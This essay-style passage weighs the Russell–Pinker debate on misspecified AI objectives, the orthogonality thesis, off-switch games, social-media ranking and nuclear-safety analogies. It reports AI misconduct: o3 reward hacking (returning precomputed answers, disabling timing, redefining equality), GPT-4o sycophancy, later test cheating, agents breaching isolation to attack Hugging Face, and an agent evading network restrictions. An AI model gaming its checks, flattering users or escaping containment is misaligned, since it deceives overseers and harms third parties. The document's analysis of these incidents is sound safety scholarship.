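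They ask why a machine could widen its frame enough to think of dangerous plans but not enough to question them. Their example is "AlphaGo+++", a hugely improved Go program. In the frightening stories about AI, it can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing all humans to improve its chances of winning. Yet it apparently can't think that people should keep their promises, or that "Some things are more important than me winning at Go." They find this limit arbitrary. Russell's robot also widens its frame when it realizes that it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, so they would ask why it can't wonder whether the coffee matters.

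Even if this argument succeeds, much of Russell's still stands. Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable instrumental system could do very significant and perhaps catastrophic damage if people designed or used it badly. They deny only that such a system would be the superintelligence of the standard argument, and they say that they could be wrong and that the subject is worth investigating. Russell, whom they quote, defines intelligence instrumentally, so his argument doesn't depend on a machine being wise about ends.

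In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals, and doubts only that reflection would often change them. He gives the same reason Omohundro gave for expecting machines to preserve their goals. A machine that maximizes paperclips would judge a switch to preserving ecosystems by how many paperclips the switch would produce, so it would usually keep its original goal.

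Häggström does describe an exception. A more powerful machine captures the paperclip maximizer and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximizer refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor finds. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as big as Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. The maximizer obeys and rewrites its goal, because obeying produces more paperclips.

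Cases like this show that the orthogonality thesis has a strong and a weak version, which Häggström had distinguished with Miller and Yampolskiy in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020). The strong version holds that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal in any environment. The weak version holds only that nearly any such combination is possible in some environment. The captured paperclip maximizer violates the strong version because its goal couldn't survive in its environment.

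Häggström answers the list of thoughts by separating two meanings of "accessible", being able to consider a thought and being able to conclude that it is true. The Go program can certainly consider whether killing all humans has negative utility, but it won't conclude that it does, because to a machine whose only goal is to win at Go, negative utility means fewer wins. This needn't be a failure of intelligence, since part of being intelligent is not accepting falsehoods. A more intelligent mind is less likely, for example, to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

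One can object that "negative utility" ought to mean bad in itself and not just bad for winning at Go. Häggström first considers a standard that doesn't depend on the machine's goal, such as the number of violations of the Ten Commandments. The machine could easily work out that killing everybody would increase that number, but it would carry on because its goal doesn't include obeying the commandments. For such a discovery to stop the machine, three disputed philosophical claims would all have to be true: there is an objective morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and discovering it compels the agent to obey. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that all three claims are true, but concedes that if they are, his defense mostly fails.

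Häggström also admits to some circularity. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why such an intelligent machine couldn't move beyond maximizing paperclips. Häggström replied that a machine that did so could never have had that goal. But this reply assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which is part of the dispute. The Tall Order also might not save humanity. If the true morality requires maximizing pleasure, a machine that obeyed it might turn people into what Bostrom calls hedonium, matter arranged to hold as much pleasure as possible.

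Häggström has the stronger argument about the line between thoughts, because the line isn't arbitrary for a machine with a fixed goal. The machine can think about both robbing a bank for the bribe money and the value of keeping promises, but a thought affects what the machine does only if it changes how many games the machine expects to win. The first might do that, and the second wouldn't.

The remaining objection is that real machines may not have fixed goals. Häggström considers it debatable whether even people have final goals, and people are the only generally intelligent beings anyone has studied. His reply doesn't show that a machine able to think about everything people think about would keep one goal, as the paperclip maximizer does. The orthogonality thesis doesn't show this either, because it is only the claim that such a machine is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*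 criticizes a "switcheroo" in which people defend this modest claim and then talk as though they had shown that hostile AI is likely.

Häggström's final step is too weak to close this gap. He argues that because nobody can be certain of the Tall Order, the probability of catastrophe isn't zero and the argument for risk stands. But Pinker also granted a probability above zero to his toxic killer gerbils. Häggström sees the problem and says he doesn't mean a tiny probability. He puts the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at around 10 percent, but refers readers to one of his books for the reasons.

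### The genie that understood

When Pinker and Mitchell were writing, no machine could reliably interpret an ordinary request, so people could only guess how one that could would behave. Language models later made it possible to observe this. In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that these models counted against some earlier warnings about AI, especially MIRI's.

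In one of those warnings, Yudkowsky imagined a person whose mother is trapped in a burning building. The person wishes for her to be farther from the center of the building, and the genie throws her out of it. The wish left out her survival, her health and many other things the person cared about. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, generally did what he intended rather than what he literally said. It also gave reasonable answers to most ethical questions.

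Barnett claimed that MIRI had been wrong to expect what it called the *value identification problem* to be hard. This is the problem of producing a usable function that scores any outcome by how good it is. He didn't claim that anybody at MIRI had expected a superintelligent machine to misunderstand people. A machine that understands human values isn't enough to solve the problem, because it might lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 could tell users openly which outcomes were good and which were bad, about as reliably as an average person. Barnett thought people could soon ask a model like it about any outcome and use the answers as an adequate "human value function". He left open how to make another machine care about maximizing that function.

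Yudkowsky replied that at no point since 1996 had he thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict which outcomes people would approve of. He said the hard part was shaping what the machine prefers. MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett himself quotes, supports his account. According to the agenda, building a system smart enough to figure out the intended goals isn't sufficient, because people have figured out what natural selection "intended" sex for and still see nothing wrong with contraceptives.

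Another participant asked how a model's moral judgment would help. A programmer could also tell a machine to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what was good, the participant argued, and nobody thinks that would solve the problem. Others replied that the comparison was unfair because a stranger on the phone is slower than the machine and knows nothing about its decision, whereas a language model built into the machine could follow all of its reasoning. Vojta Kovarik, another participant, thought that current models do care about people's preferences. He saw the unsolved problem as making powerful systems care *robustly*, so that they keep caring under much more optimization.

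Barnett has a fair case about the history. In the 2017 talk about the enchanted broom, Soares said the *first* difficulty was that Mickey Mouse's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett also quotes one of Yudkowsky's colleagues admitting that neither of them had expected machines to handle language this well so early. But Yudkowsky is right that MIRI had long treated making a machine care as a separate problem, and building a machine that answers questions well doesn't solve it.

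Barnett's argument affects Russell's case more directly than Yudkowsky's, because Russell's depends on people being unable to state everything they care about. In 2020 he told Pinker that getting very close to the true human ranking of futures would be very hard, and added, "We literally do not have a clue how to do that." A model that can judge most outcomes as well as an ordinary person gives us at least some idea of how to do it. Such a model would surely rate an orange sky with pink stripes as bad, even if nobody had listed the color of the sky as something people care about.

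But a machine that optimizes for a judge's approval will also find the judge's mistakes. Suppose a language model rates plans, and one in every thousand is a terrible plan that it gives the top mark. A machine that picks the highest-rated of ten plans has only about a 1 percent chance of coming across such a plan. The chance rises to about 63 percent with a thousand plans and almost 100 percent with ten thousand, even though the judge is just as accurate. Russell's argument about extreme values applies here too, with the judge's errors in place of the forgotten variables. How serious the problem is depends on how rare the errors are and whether the machine tends to search where they occur.

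### When the model answers "no"

Researchers can now test whether a machine's knowledge of what people intend governs what it does. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task. In older cases, the machine clearly did not know what people intended. A program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for instance, had no information about what the objects on the screen represented or how its designers meant it to play.

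METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes cases that are harder to excuse. METR, which tests how much AI systems can do on their own, gave recent models programming and AI research tasks scored by a computer program. It asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's code found the correct answer that the scoring program had already worked out, returned it, and disabled the mechanism that would have measured its real running time. On another task, o3 redefined "equals" so that any comparison with the right answer came out true.

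METR detected reward hacking in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on HCAST, one of its sets of tasks, and in about 30 percent of the model's runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually did it in every run. METR thinks the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench partly because the model could read the whole scoring function. The figures are for an early version of o3, and METR says its methods may have missed many cases.

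After o3 had produced its plan for the graphics-chip task, METR asked whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks it reliably said that it had acted as the user intended, so it didn't always identify its own behavior as cheating.

Ten answers of "no" don't prove that the model had already made this judgment when it chose the plan, because it might have recognized the problem only when METR asked. METR got stronger evidence from another task, in which it added different sentences to the instructions and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and it still planned to hack in most runs. When the instructions presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 planned to hack in 14 runs out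 of 20. In the runs with an instruction not to cheat, o3 had been told what the user wanted before it made its plan.

o3's behavior counts against Pinker's claim that such a failure requires an "imbecilic" machine. Getting around the scoring program took considerable skill, and on at least one task o3 could also say that this wasn't what the user wanted. The behavior also poses a problem for Mitchell, because o3 had absorbed a great deal of common sense from human writing, yet on these tasks it didn't temper o3's pursuit of the score. She could answer that o3 isn't generally intelligent in her sense, but she has set that standard so high that her claim is hard to test on any existing system.

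The results are also much less serious than the catastrophe Russell warns about. METR calls the cheating relatively benign and says that situations in which it would cause substantial harm are rather contrived. The model may have treated the tasks as a game in which finding a loophole was part of the challenge, and METR suspects that even the version about real research seemed artificial to the model. On HCAST, METR detected no hacking in more than 99 percent of runs.

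METR attributes this behavior to conflicts in how companies train these models. Some training rewards high scores on tasks that a program can check, and some rewards doing what users and developers want. METR's tasks probably resemble the first kind of training more closely, so the models pursued high scores. On this account, how far a model's understanding governs its actions depends on its training and situation, not on its intelligence alone.

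*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* supports this with a separate test of five models in four scenarios, most adapted from work by METR and Palisade Research. Again o3 hacked by far the most, often after being told not to. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 hacked less than the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so newer models don't always hack more. The test was rough, since another language model judged the results using a single prompt.

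Both sets of results come from 2024 and 2025 models, which newer ones overtook long ago. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows that later systems can also go far beyond what their task was meant to allow. It doesn't provide a rate to compare with METR's, or a second test of METR's question about the user's intention.

The model's answer of "no" is also the kind of judgment Barnett hoped people could use. If o3 can recognize that a plan isn't what the user wanted, an engineer can have a model check every plan and block the bad ones. METR considers the related idea of training a model against a monitor that penalizes it when it is caught cheating. It warns that this would also reward cheating the monitor can't detect, and cites OpenAI work in which such training sometimes led models to cheat in cleverer ways. METR would rather have developers use the monitor to find and close loopholes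 in the scoring. In 2025 that was still fairly easy, because o3 described its tricks openly and its programs usually failed in obvious ways.

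## Would engineers find a wrong objective before it did serious damage?

Russell once remarked that nobody in civil engineering talks about "building bridges that don't fall down", because engineers just call it building bridges. Pinker has used the remark against him, quoting it in the 2018 excerpt in Popular Science and again on the Future of Life Institute podcast, where he said it came from an interview. He didn't name the interview either time, and Russell did not dispute the wording.

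Pinker takes the remark as a description of what engineers already do. In his view, competent people build safety into whatever they make, so an AI that avoids flooding towns "is just AI, it's not AI with extra safeguards." In the 2018 excerpt he says AI is like any other technology, which people develop in small steps, test before use and keep adjusting. Nobody who works this way would hand an untested system control of a country's infrastructure.

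Russell wanted AI researchers to start working as civil engineers do, which implies they weren't yet doing so. In January 2015 he drafted an open letter asking researchers to look beyond making AI more powerful. That spring, in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he said the field should aim for machines "provably aligned" with human values. He also recalled that when he wrote the first edition of his textbook, people in AI weren't thinking much about what would happen if they succeeded. Civil engineers don't need to say they want bridges "that don't fall down" because they know how to calculate loads and have studied many collapses, and Russell didn't think AI had anything comparable for objectives.

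The disagreement had already caused a quarrel before the podcast. *Enlightenment Now* listed Russell among the AI experts who publicly doubted that advanced AI threatened humanity. In *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment*, a hostile Salon article, Torres (2019) reported that Russell had called this "an incorrect characterization" in an email. Russell objected to being listed, not to Pinker's use of the bridge remark.

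Pinker answered in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), published on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog, Why Evolution Is True. He pointed out that the article in which Russell worried about badly designed AI also gave "reasons for optimism" and listed five ways of managing the risk. He wrote that even his Cuisinart has a safety guard, and accused Russell of a "two-step" in which he first imagined an outlandish technology without obvious safeguards and then announced that it must have them.

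This complaint is fair if somebody offers the paperclip story as a forecast. But a food processor has a guard because people know what the blade would do to a finger. Russell is worried about harms that nobody has thought of, such as a change in the color of the sky, which have no obvious safeguard. Listing ways to manage a risk also doesn't show that anyone is managing it.

On the podcast, Pinker also distinguished ordinary engineering talk about how a system could fail from speculation about how the human species might end. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) gives a reason not to rely too heavily on that distinction. It objects to the view that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, because this would exclude many projects that aim to prevent harm from AI but don't use engineering methods. A thought experiment about a badly chosen objective could also help prevent harm, even if engineers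 wouldn't consider it part of their job.

### Small steps

Russell himself made a good argument for Pinker's side in 2015, when he told Quanta Magazine that companies would have a "huge economic incentive" to get a machine's values right. If a domestic robot cooked the cat because the fridge was empty and the children were hungry, he said, people would stop buying domestic robots. Market pressure works well here because the harm is obvious, happens at once and falls on the customer.

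Russell said he didn't know whether engineers would need a better and better account of human values to keep more intelligent machines well behaved, or whether an account that worked for a weak machine would keep working as machines improved. If the same account keeps working, building in small steps is a very good method, because each success carries over to the next machine.

The earlier example of a machine whose objective leaves out c shows how small steps can help even if the first possibility is true. Suppose engineers release a slightly stronger version each year and ask people how they are doing. They get plenty of warning, because well-being starts to drop long before people are worse off than they were without the machine. But engineers who look only at the machine's score see it improve every year until the disaster. And if one new version cuts c from 10 units to 0.01, even the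 engineers who ask people get no warning.

Pinker's method depends on how big the steps are and on whether anyone measures something other than what the machine is optimizing. Testing takes little effort when the measure is a number the system already reports, and engineers are tempted to rely on that number.

### The Pentium and the limits of proof

Russell first replied to Pinker about testing that engineers can't even test ordinary computer products thoroughly. He said that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications and still missed a fault in the multiplication circuit. The fault was actually in division. The chip went on sale in 1993, and in 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, noticed that it was giving wrong answers. Intel eventually offered every owner a replacement and took a $475 million charge.

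The mistake makes no difference to Russell's point. Intel estimated that the chip would get about one in nine billion random divisions wrong. At that rate, a billion random tests have about a one in ten chance of finding an error. A million owners who each do 9,000 random divisions will do nine billion in total, and can expect about one error among them. Users try far more cases than testers do, so some faults will appear only after release.

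Pinker could accept all of this, since a user found the fault, the company paid for it, and chip makers learned to do better. Russell said that hardware designers now make more use of *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification for every possible input. He thought it would have caught the Pentium fault, and complained that American software engineers still considered it too difficult and "very European".

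But formal verification would not catch a misspecified objective. The Pentium's specification was correct, since everyone agrees what 10 divided by 4 should be, but the chip failed to meet it. A machine with a wrong objective does harm by meeting its specification. An engineer might prove that the controller at Pinker's dam will hold the water at the target level whatever the weather, and the proof would be valid even if the controller did so by flooding the town.

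Russell therefore distinguishes verifying a program from verifying what happens when it runs in the world. In 2015 he used air traffic control to explain how engineers try to do the latter. They write a deliberately cautious description of the aircraft, including limits on how fast a plane can accelerate. They then prove that no two planes will collide as long as every plane stays within those limits. The proof holds for real planes if the description covers everything real planes do.

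This method requires a description of the world and a statement of what must not happen. It suits planes because people understand how they move and agree that they shouldn't collide. For a general-purpose machine, Russell told Pinker, engineers would have to show that the machine and the world together will develop "in ways that we are certain to be pleased about." He said control theorists can prove such things for a few simple systems but not for more complex ones. Testing is no easier, because it would mean simulating the whole world and every way the machine could use it.

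Proofs about what a machine is trying to do also get harder when the machine can affect more of the world. In the Quanta Magazine interview, Russell discussed DQN, a Google DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games by trying to raise the score. He thought it would be fairly easy to prove that DQN could never change its goal, because it could act only inside the game. With a robot arm, it might be able to reach the console and alter whatever produces the number on the screen. Engineers would then have the harder task of proving that it never would.

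Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Russell said that if a machine can rewrite itself as any program, nobody can prove that every version it might become will behave well. Engineers can avoid part of this problem by not letting the machine make changes they can't check. Pinker favors this kind of restriction on a machine's power.

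Pinker might also object that Russell wants a stronger guarantee for AI than anyone expects for a bridge. On the podcast, Russell described his aim as AI over which people keep power forever, "no matter how powerful the AI system is". Civil engineers don't prove that a bridge will never fail. They estimate the heaviest load, add a margin and accept a small risk, and Pinker is right that no system has zero risk. But the margin on a bridge works because wind and traffic don't search for the load that the designer forgot, whereas an optimizer searches for higher scores. If a gap in its objective offers a higher score, a better search is more likely to find it.

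### Whose lesson is nuclear power?

Russell and Pinker both used nuclear power as evidence, and both think the world would have been better off with more of it. Russell cited France, where most electricity is nuclear, cheap and reliable. They disagree about what went wrong in other countries.

Russell said the nuclear industry had assured the public that its experts understood safety and that there would be no accidents. After Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, voters in several countries decided they would rather do without nuclear power. He compared people who don't want to discuss how AI might fail with the Communist Party committee at Chernobyl, which kept insisting that nothing bad was happening. He argued that if AI has an accident of that kind, people will reject it and lose its benefits too.

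Pinker thinks the fear of nuclear power did more damage than nuclear accidents. He said that Three Mile Island killed no one and that the deaths at Fukushima came from a botched evacuation. He called Chernobyl "Soviet bungling" and said that even it killed fewer people than burning fossil fuels kills in a day. He thinks the real catastrophe is that other countries didn't build reactors as France did, because doing so would have done much to solve climate change.

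The numbers mostly support Pinker. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies estimated that up to 4,000 of the people most exposed at Chernobyl would eventually die from the radiation. Estimates of deaths from fossil fuel air pollution vary widely, but many are in the millions a year, or thousands a day. Russell also exaggerated when he said that Chernobyl had cut the nuclear industry by a factor of ten or more. Construction of new plants fell steeply, but the world's reactors produce more electricity today than they did in 1986.

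Fukushima supports Russell on whether engineers catch faults in time. As he said, nobody can call the Japanese industry unsophisticated or unconcerned with safety. In 2008, engineers at TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, calculated that a tsunami there could exceed 15 meters, while the plant's design allowed for less than 6. The company asked for more study and had not raised its defenses when the tsunami hit three years later. Pinker's account of engineering includes both anticipating failures and adjusting the design, but a company can do the first without the second, as TEPCO did.

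Pinker's warning about fear is still a good argument about what to do. Frightening stories can make the public reject a useful technology, even if the people telling them only want better engineering. But much of the fear of nuclear power came from real accidents. Anyone who wants people to stay calm about AI therefore has a strong reason to want its failures discussed before they occur.

### Ranking by clicks

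Russell's example of a wrong objective already in use came from social media. He closed the podcast by recounting an exchange with LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook. In Russell's telling, LeCun said that only somebody extremely stupid would put an incorrect objective into a powerful system and release it worldwide. Russell asked whether he meant something like click-through, the rate at which people click on what they see. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped using it years ago. When Russell asked why, LeCun said that it "was the incorrect objective."

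The case supports both Russell and Pinker. A company with excellent engineers gave a system the wrong objective and applied it to a large part of humanity, which Pinker says people don't do. But the same engineers then noticed the problem and replaced the objective, as Pinker says engineers do.

The replacement was also imperfect. The Washington Post reported in October 2021, from internal documents, that Facebook's ranking system began counting each emoji reaction, including the angry one, as five likes in 2017. Facebook's own researchers found that posts that drew angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation. The company lowered the angry reaction's weight in steps and set it to zero in September 2020. So engineers found this fault too, but it took them about three years.

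In the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?*, Russell makes a much stronger claim about what such systems do to people. He says that an algorithm gets the most clicks by using the sequence of posts it shows to change its users, bit by bit, into people who click more, and not by finding what already interests them.

For example, suppose a person clicks on 20 of every 100 posts in a varied feed. A feed of increasingly extreme posts puts the person off at first and gets only 10 clicks from the first 100 posts, but the person acquires a taste for it and clicks on 40 of every 100 after that.

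| Posts shown | Clicks, varied feed | Clicks, extreme feed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 10 |
| 200 | 40 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 370 |

A program that maximizes clicks over the first 100 posts chooses the varied feed, but one that maximizes clicks over 1,000 posts chooses the feed that changes the person, although it has no concept of changing anyone. Russell's claim therefore holds only if content can alter people's tastes in this way and the ranking system either was built to maximize clicks over a long enough period or happened to learn a policy that does.

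Russell told the World Economic Forum that social media algorithms have learned to manipulate people, "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built". He doesn't claim to have observed this on a real platform, and said the facts are "hidden away in the vaults of the social media companies".

In a 2023 study in *Science*, Andrew Guess and colleagues, who worked with Meta, switched a random group of Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, so the usual ranking was increasing use as intended. But the switch had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on how polarized they were.

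That result counts against the idea that the ranking algorithm was continually pushing people apart, but it may be weak evidence about changes that had already happened. In a 2023 experiment on X, which Germain Gauthier and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, people who moved from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted toward conservative positions on some questions, but people who moved the other way did not shift back. The algorithm had led users to follow new accounts, and they kept following those accounts after it was turned off. Neither switch significantly changed how hostile people felt toward the other party.

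Smitha Milli and colleagues tested something closer to Russell's basic argument that the objective differs from what people want. They compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected in early 2023 with those the same users would have seen in chronological order. The ranking showed people more angry political posts and more hostility toward the other side. When asked, users didn't prefer the political posts the ranking had selected for them.

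The evidence supports the modest version of Russell's claim. Engagement is a poor substitute for what people say they want, and a ranked feed can change some opinions in ways that persist after people stop using it. But none of these experiments shows that a platform's algorithm learned to change people so that they would click more later. The X result could come from the accounts the algorithm happened to promote, without any such learning.

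Social media is also a hard case for Pinker's method, because the harm is more difficult to see than a collapsed bridge. Russell says that users whose views have changed don't complain, since they think their new views are right and their old ones were mistaken. He compares algorithms with medicines, which governments came to regulate over about a century, after bad drugs had killed and injured a great many people. He says that nobody has yet built a comparable system of trials for algorithms, and that the companies hold most of the data independent researchers would need.

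### Is the fossil fuel industry a misdirected machine?

Russell's other example on the podcast came from the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who suggests thinking of a corporation as an algorithm that maximizes a badly designed objective, such as the value of its future profits. Its employees are parts of the algorithm. Their own wishes for the future count for little, and their jobs gradually reshape them. Large groups can do things no individual could, such as putting a person on the moon, so in some ways a corporation is already superintelligent. Russell applied this to the fossil fuel industry, which he said had "outwitted" the rest of the human race even though people had pointed out the danger a hundred years ago.

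Pinker's "simpler explanation" is that people like energy, fossil fuels are the most convenient source, and nobody has had to pay for the damage.

The last part of Pinker's explanation is very close to Russell's. Suppose a power company can produce some electricity for $40 and sell it for $50, and the smoke does $20 of damage to people who neither buy nor sell it. The company goes ahead because it makes $10, though everyone together is $10 worse off. If the government charged the company $20 for the smoke, the company would lose $10, so it would stop. Economists call the damage an externality, and Russell used the same word. In terms of the misspecified-objective argument, the damage is a variable missing from the company's objective, and the charge adds it.

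Pinker is otherwise right that nobody had to trick people into wanting warm houses and cars. Saying that the industry outwitted humanity leaves out its billions of willing customers. Hillis's comparison also doesn't show that humans would lose control of an artificial optimizer, because a company can't think faster than the people in it, and those people can leave, testify or vote for a carbon tax.

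It does show that knowing about a wrong objective isn't enough to get it corrected. Scientists, governments and the companies themselves have understood for decades what the objective leaves out, but correcting it is slow because many people gain from leaving it as it is. Pinker's own explanation implies this, which is a problem for anyone who expects engineers to notice faults and fix them. Engineers may see that an AI system's objective is wrong, but it may still go uncorrected because the product is selling.

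Pinker replied on the podcast that we need to choose the right worries. He noted that people in the 1970s feared petroleum would run out, whereas the trouble now is that there is too much of it. He thought fears about overpopulation and genetically modified crops were mistaken too. This is a reasonable argument for modesty about long-range predictions, but it has less force against problems that have already appeared in products on the market.

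### Three cases from 2025 and 2026

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT at the time. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It praised bad ideas, and OpenAI said it also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In a post on 2 May, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward to the model's training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and the company thought this reward had weakened the main one, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This is a misspecified objective of the sort Russell describes, because the added reward used approval as a proxy for help and the model got better at winning approval.

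OpenAI's tests also failed to catch the fault. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, as one would expect if the fault was that the model was too pleasing. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release the model specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the evaluations and user trial had gone well, and later wrote that this was the wrong decision.

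Pinker can cite this outcome in his favor. The harm was visible, users complained loudly and OpenAI, a rich company, reversed its decision within days, though nobody knows how many people took bad advice before then. OpenAI also said it would treat such behavior as a reason to block future releases. The correction was easy because the company still had the old version and the new model had no way to stop the company from restoring it.

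The second case concerns the tests themselves. METR reports a model's capability as a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. If a model cheats on some tasks, METR has to decide how to count those runs. Suppose that in 100 runs at a task, a model succeeds honestly 45 times, cheats 15 times and fails 40 times. Its success rate is 60 percent if cheating counts as success, 45 percent if it counts as failure, and about 53 percent if the tester drops those runs. The model falls below the halfway mark only if cheating counts as failure.

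In June 2026, METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and reported it openly, as testers had done with o3 a year earlier. METR gave the model's time horizon under three ways of scoring the cheating and did not consider the results robust. Pinker says engineers behave this way, catching problems and reporting them, but the cheating had continued despite a year of warnings. Engineers who want to proceed in small steps also need to know how much more capable each new model is, and cheating makes that harder to measure.

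The third case is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. METR reported in August that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a cybersecurity evaluation, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

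That motive fits Russell's account well. The agents were trying to raise a score, information about the scoring would help, and another company's security stood in the way. Nothing in METR's finding suggests that they were hostile to Hugging Face or wanted to rule anyone. But part of the failure was an ordinary failure of containment, and better barriers could have prevented the attack even if the agents had the same objective.

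The response was quick by the standards of the other cases. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July. But OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. It then moved to contain them, and later paused some of its training for two weeks and let outside organizations investigate.

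This case also complicates Pinker's advice on the podcast to "test the living daylights" out of a system before putting it in charge of anything. The agents did the damage while OpenAI was testing them. Testing what a capable system will do requires letting it do something, so the test is safe only if the barriers around the system work. OpenAI still had this problem in September, when another of its agents got past network restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said that, until it had better safeguards, it would pause other work in which its most capable models used tools.

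## Can a machine be built without a fixed objective?

Repairing a wrong objective after release works only if somebody notices the fault and the machine lets them fix it. Russell would rather not write the objective into the machine at all. He told Pinker on the Future of Life Institute podcast that he had proposed a kind of AI that "knows that it doesn't know what the real objectives are". His 2019 book *Human Compatible* puts the proposal as three principles, which Quanta Magazine reported in 2020. In short:

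1. The machine aims only to satisfy human preferences.
2. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. What it learns about them comes ultimately from human behavior.

In his 2022 essay, Russell uses "behavior" very broadly, to include commands, requests, permissions, inaction and the things people have built. A fence, for example, is evidence that somebody wanted to keep something in or out.

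Strictly speaking, the first principle is a fixed objective, but it refers to human preferences, which the machine has to keep learning about while it runs. In the standard model, engineers fully specify the objective before they switch the machine on. Russell treats that as a special case, suitable for backgammon and other tasks where people can state everything they want.

Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley turned the proposal into a mathematical model called an *assistance game*. A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. The machine starts with a probability for each thing the person might want and revises these probabilities as it watches her. The model builds on inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique in which a program infers the reward that would explain someone's behavior. In an assistance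 game, the person also knows that the machine is watching, so she can teach it. Someone who wants help laying a table might set the first place slowly and exactly to show the machine the arrangement.

### Why an uncertain machine would leave its switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to study the problem of the coffee robot. The robot can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or tell the person what it plans to do and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

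Suppose the robot is about to book an expensive hotel room for her. It assigns an 80 percent chance to the room being worth +10 to her and a 20 percent chance to it being worth −20, perhaps because she can't afford it. Booking at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the robot asks, and she knows what she wants, she allows the booking when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −20, so asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot therefore does better by letting her decide whether to switch it off, even without a rule requiring it to do so.

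If she makes the wrong choice 10 percent of the time, she allows a good booking with probability 0.8 × 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.2 × 0.1, so the expected value of asking is 7.2 − 0.4 = 6.8. Asking is still better than acting, as long as she is wrong less than a third of the time.

Now suppose the robot is certain that the room is worth +10. The same person would wrongly stop the booking one time in ten, so asking her is worth 9. Booking without asking is worth 10, so the robot does that.

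| What the robot believes | Act at once | Switch itself off | Ask a person who never errs | Ask a person who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of +10, 20% chance of −20 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 6.8 |
| Certainly +10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Certainly +4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3.6 |

The robot in the last row has the same evidence as the one in the first, but it replaces its two possibilities with their average and treats that average as a fact. Its expected value from acting is still 4, but it now calculates no benefit from asking. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove more generally that if the person is less than perfectly rational, a machine will reliably stay under her supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what she wants. Standard neural networks produce a single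 best prediction, so they don't meet this condition by themselves.

The robot defers to the human because it is unsure whether its plan is good and her decision to switch it off is evidence that it isn't. Without both conditions, it has no such reason to defer. For example, the robot gains nothing by leaving itself exposed to lightning that might disable it, since lightning is no more likely to strike when the plan is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

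How much doubt a robot needs to keep asking depends on the person and the stakes. The hotel robot stops asking once it is about 95 percent sure that the room is worth +10 if the person errs 10 percent of the time, and about 99.5 percent sure if she errs 1 percent of the time.

Engineers can't solve the problem by making the machine as unsure as possible about what people want, because it would then have no basis for choosing a useful action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the machine produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Extra doubt makes it easier to correct but less useful, and the loss is greater when it has more options.

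### Confident and wrong

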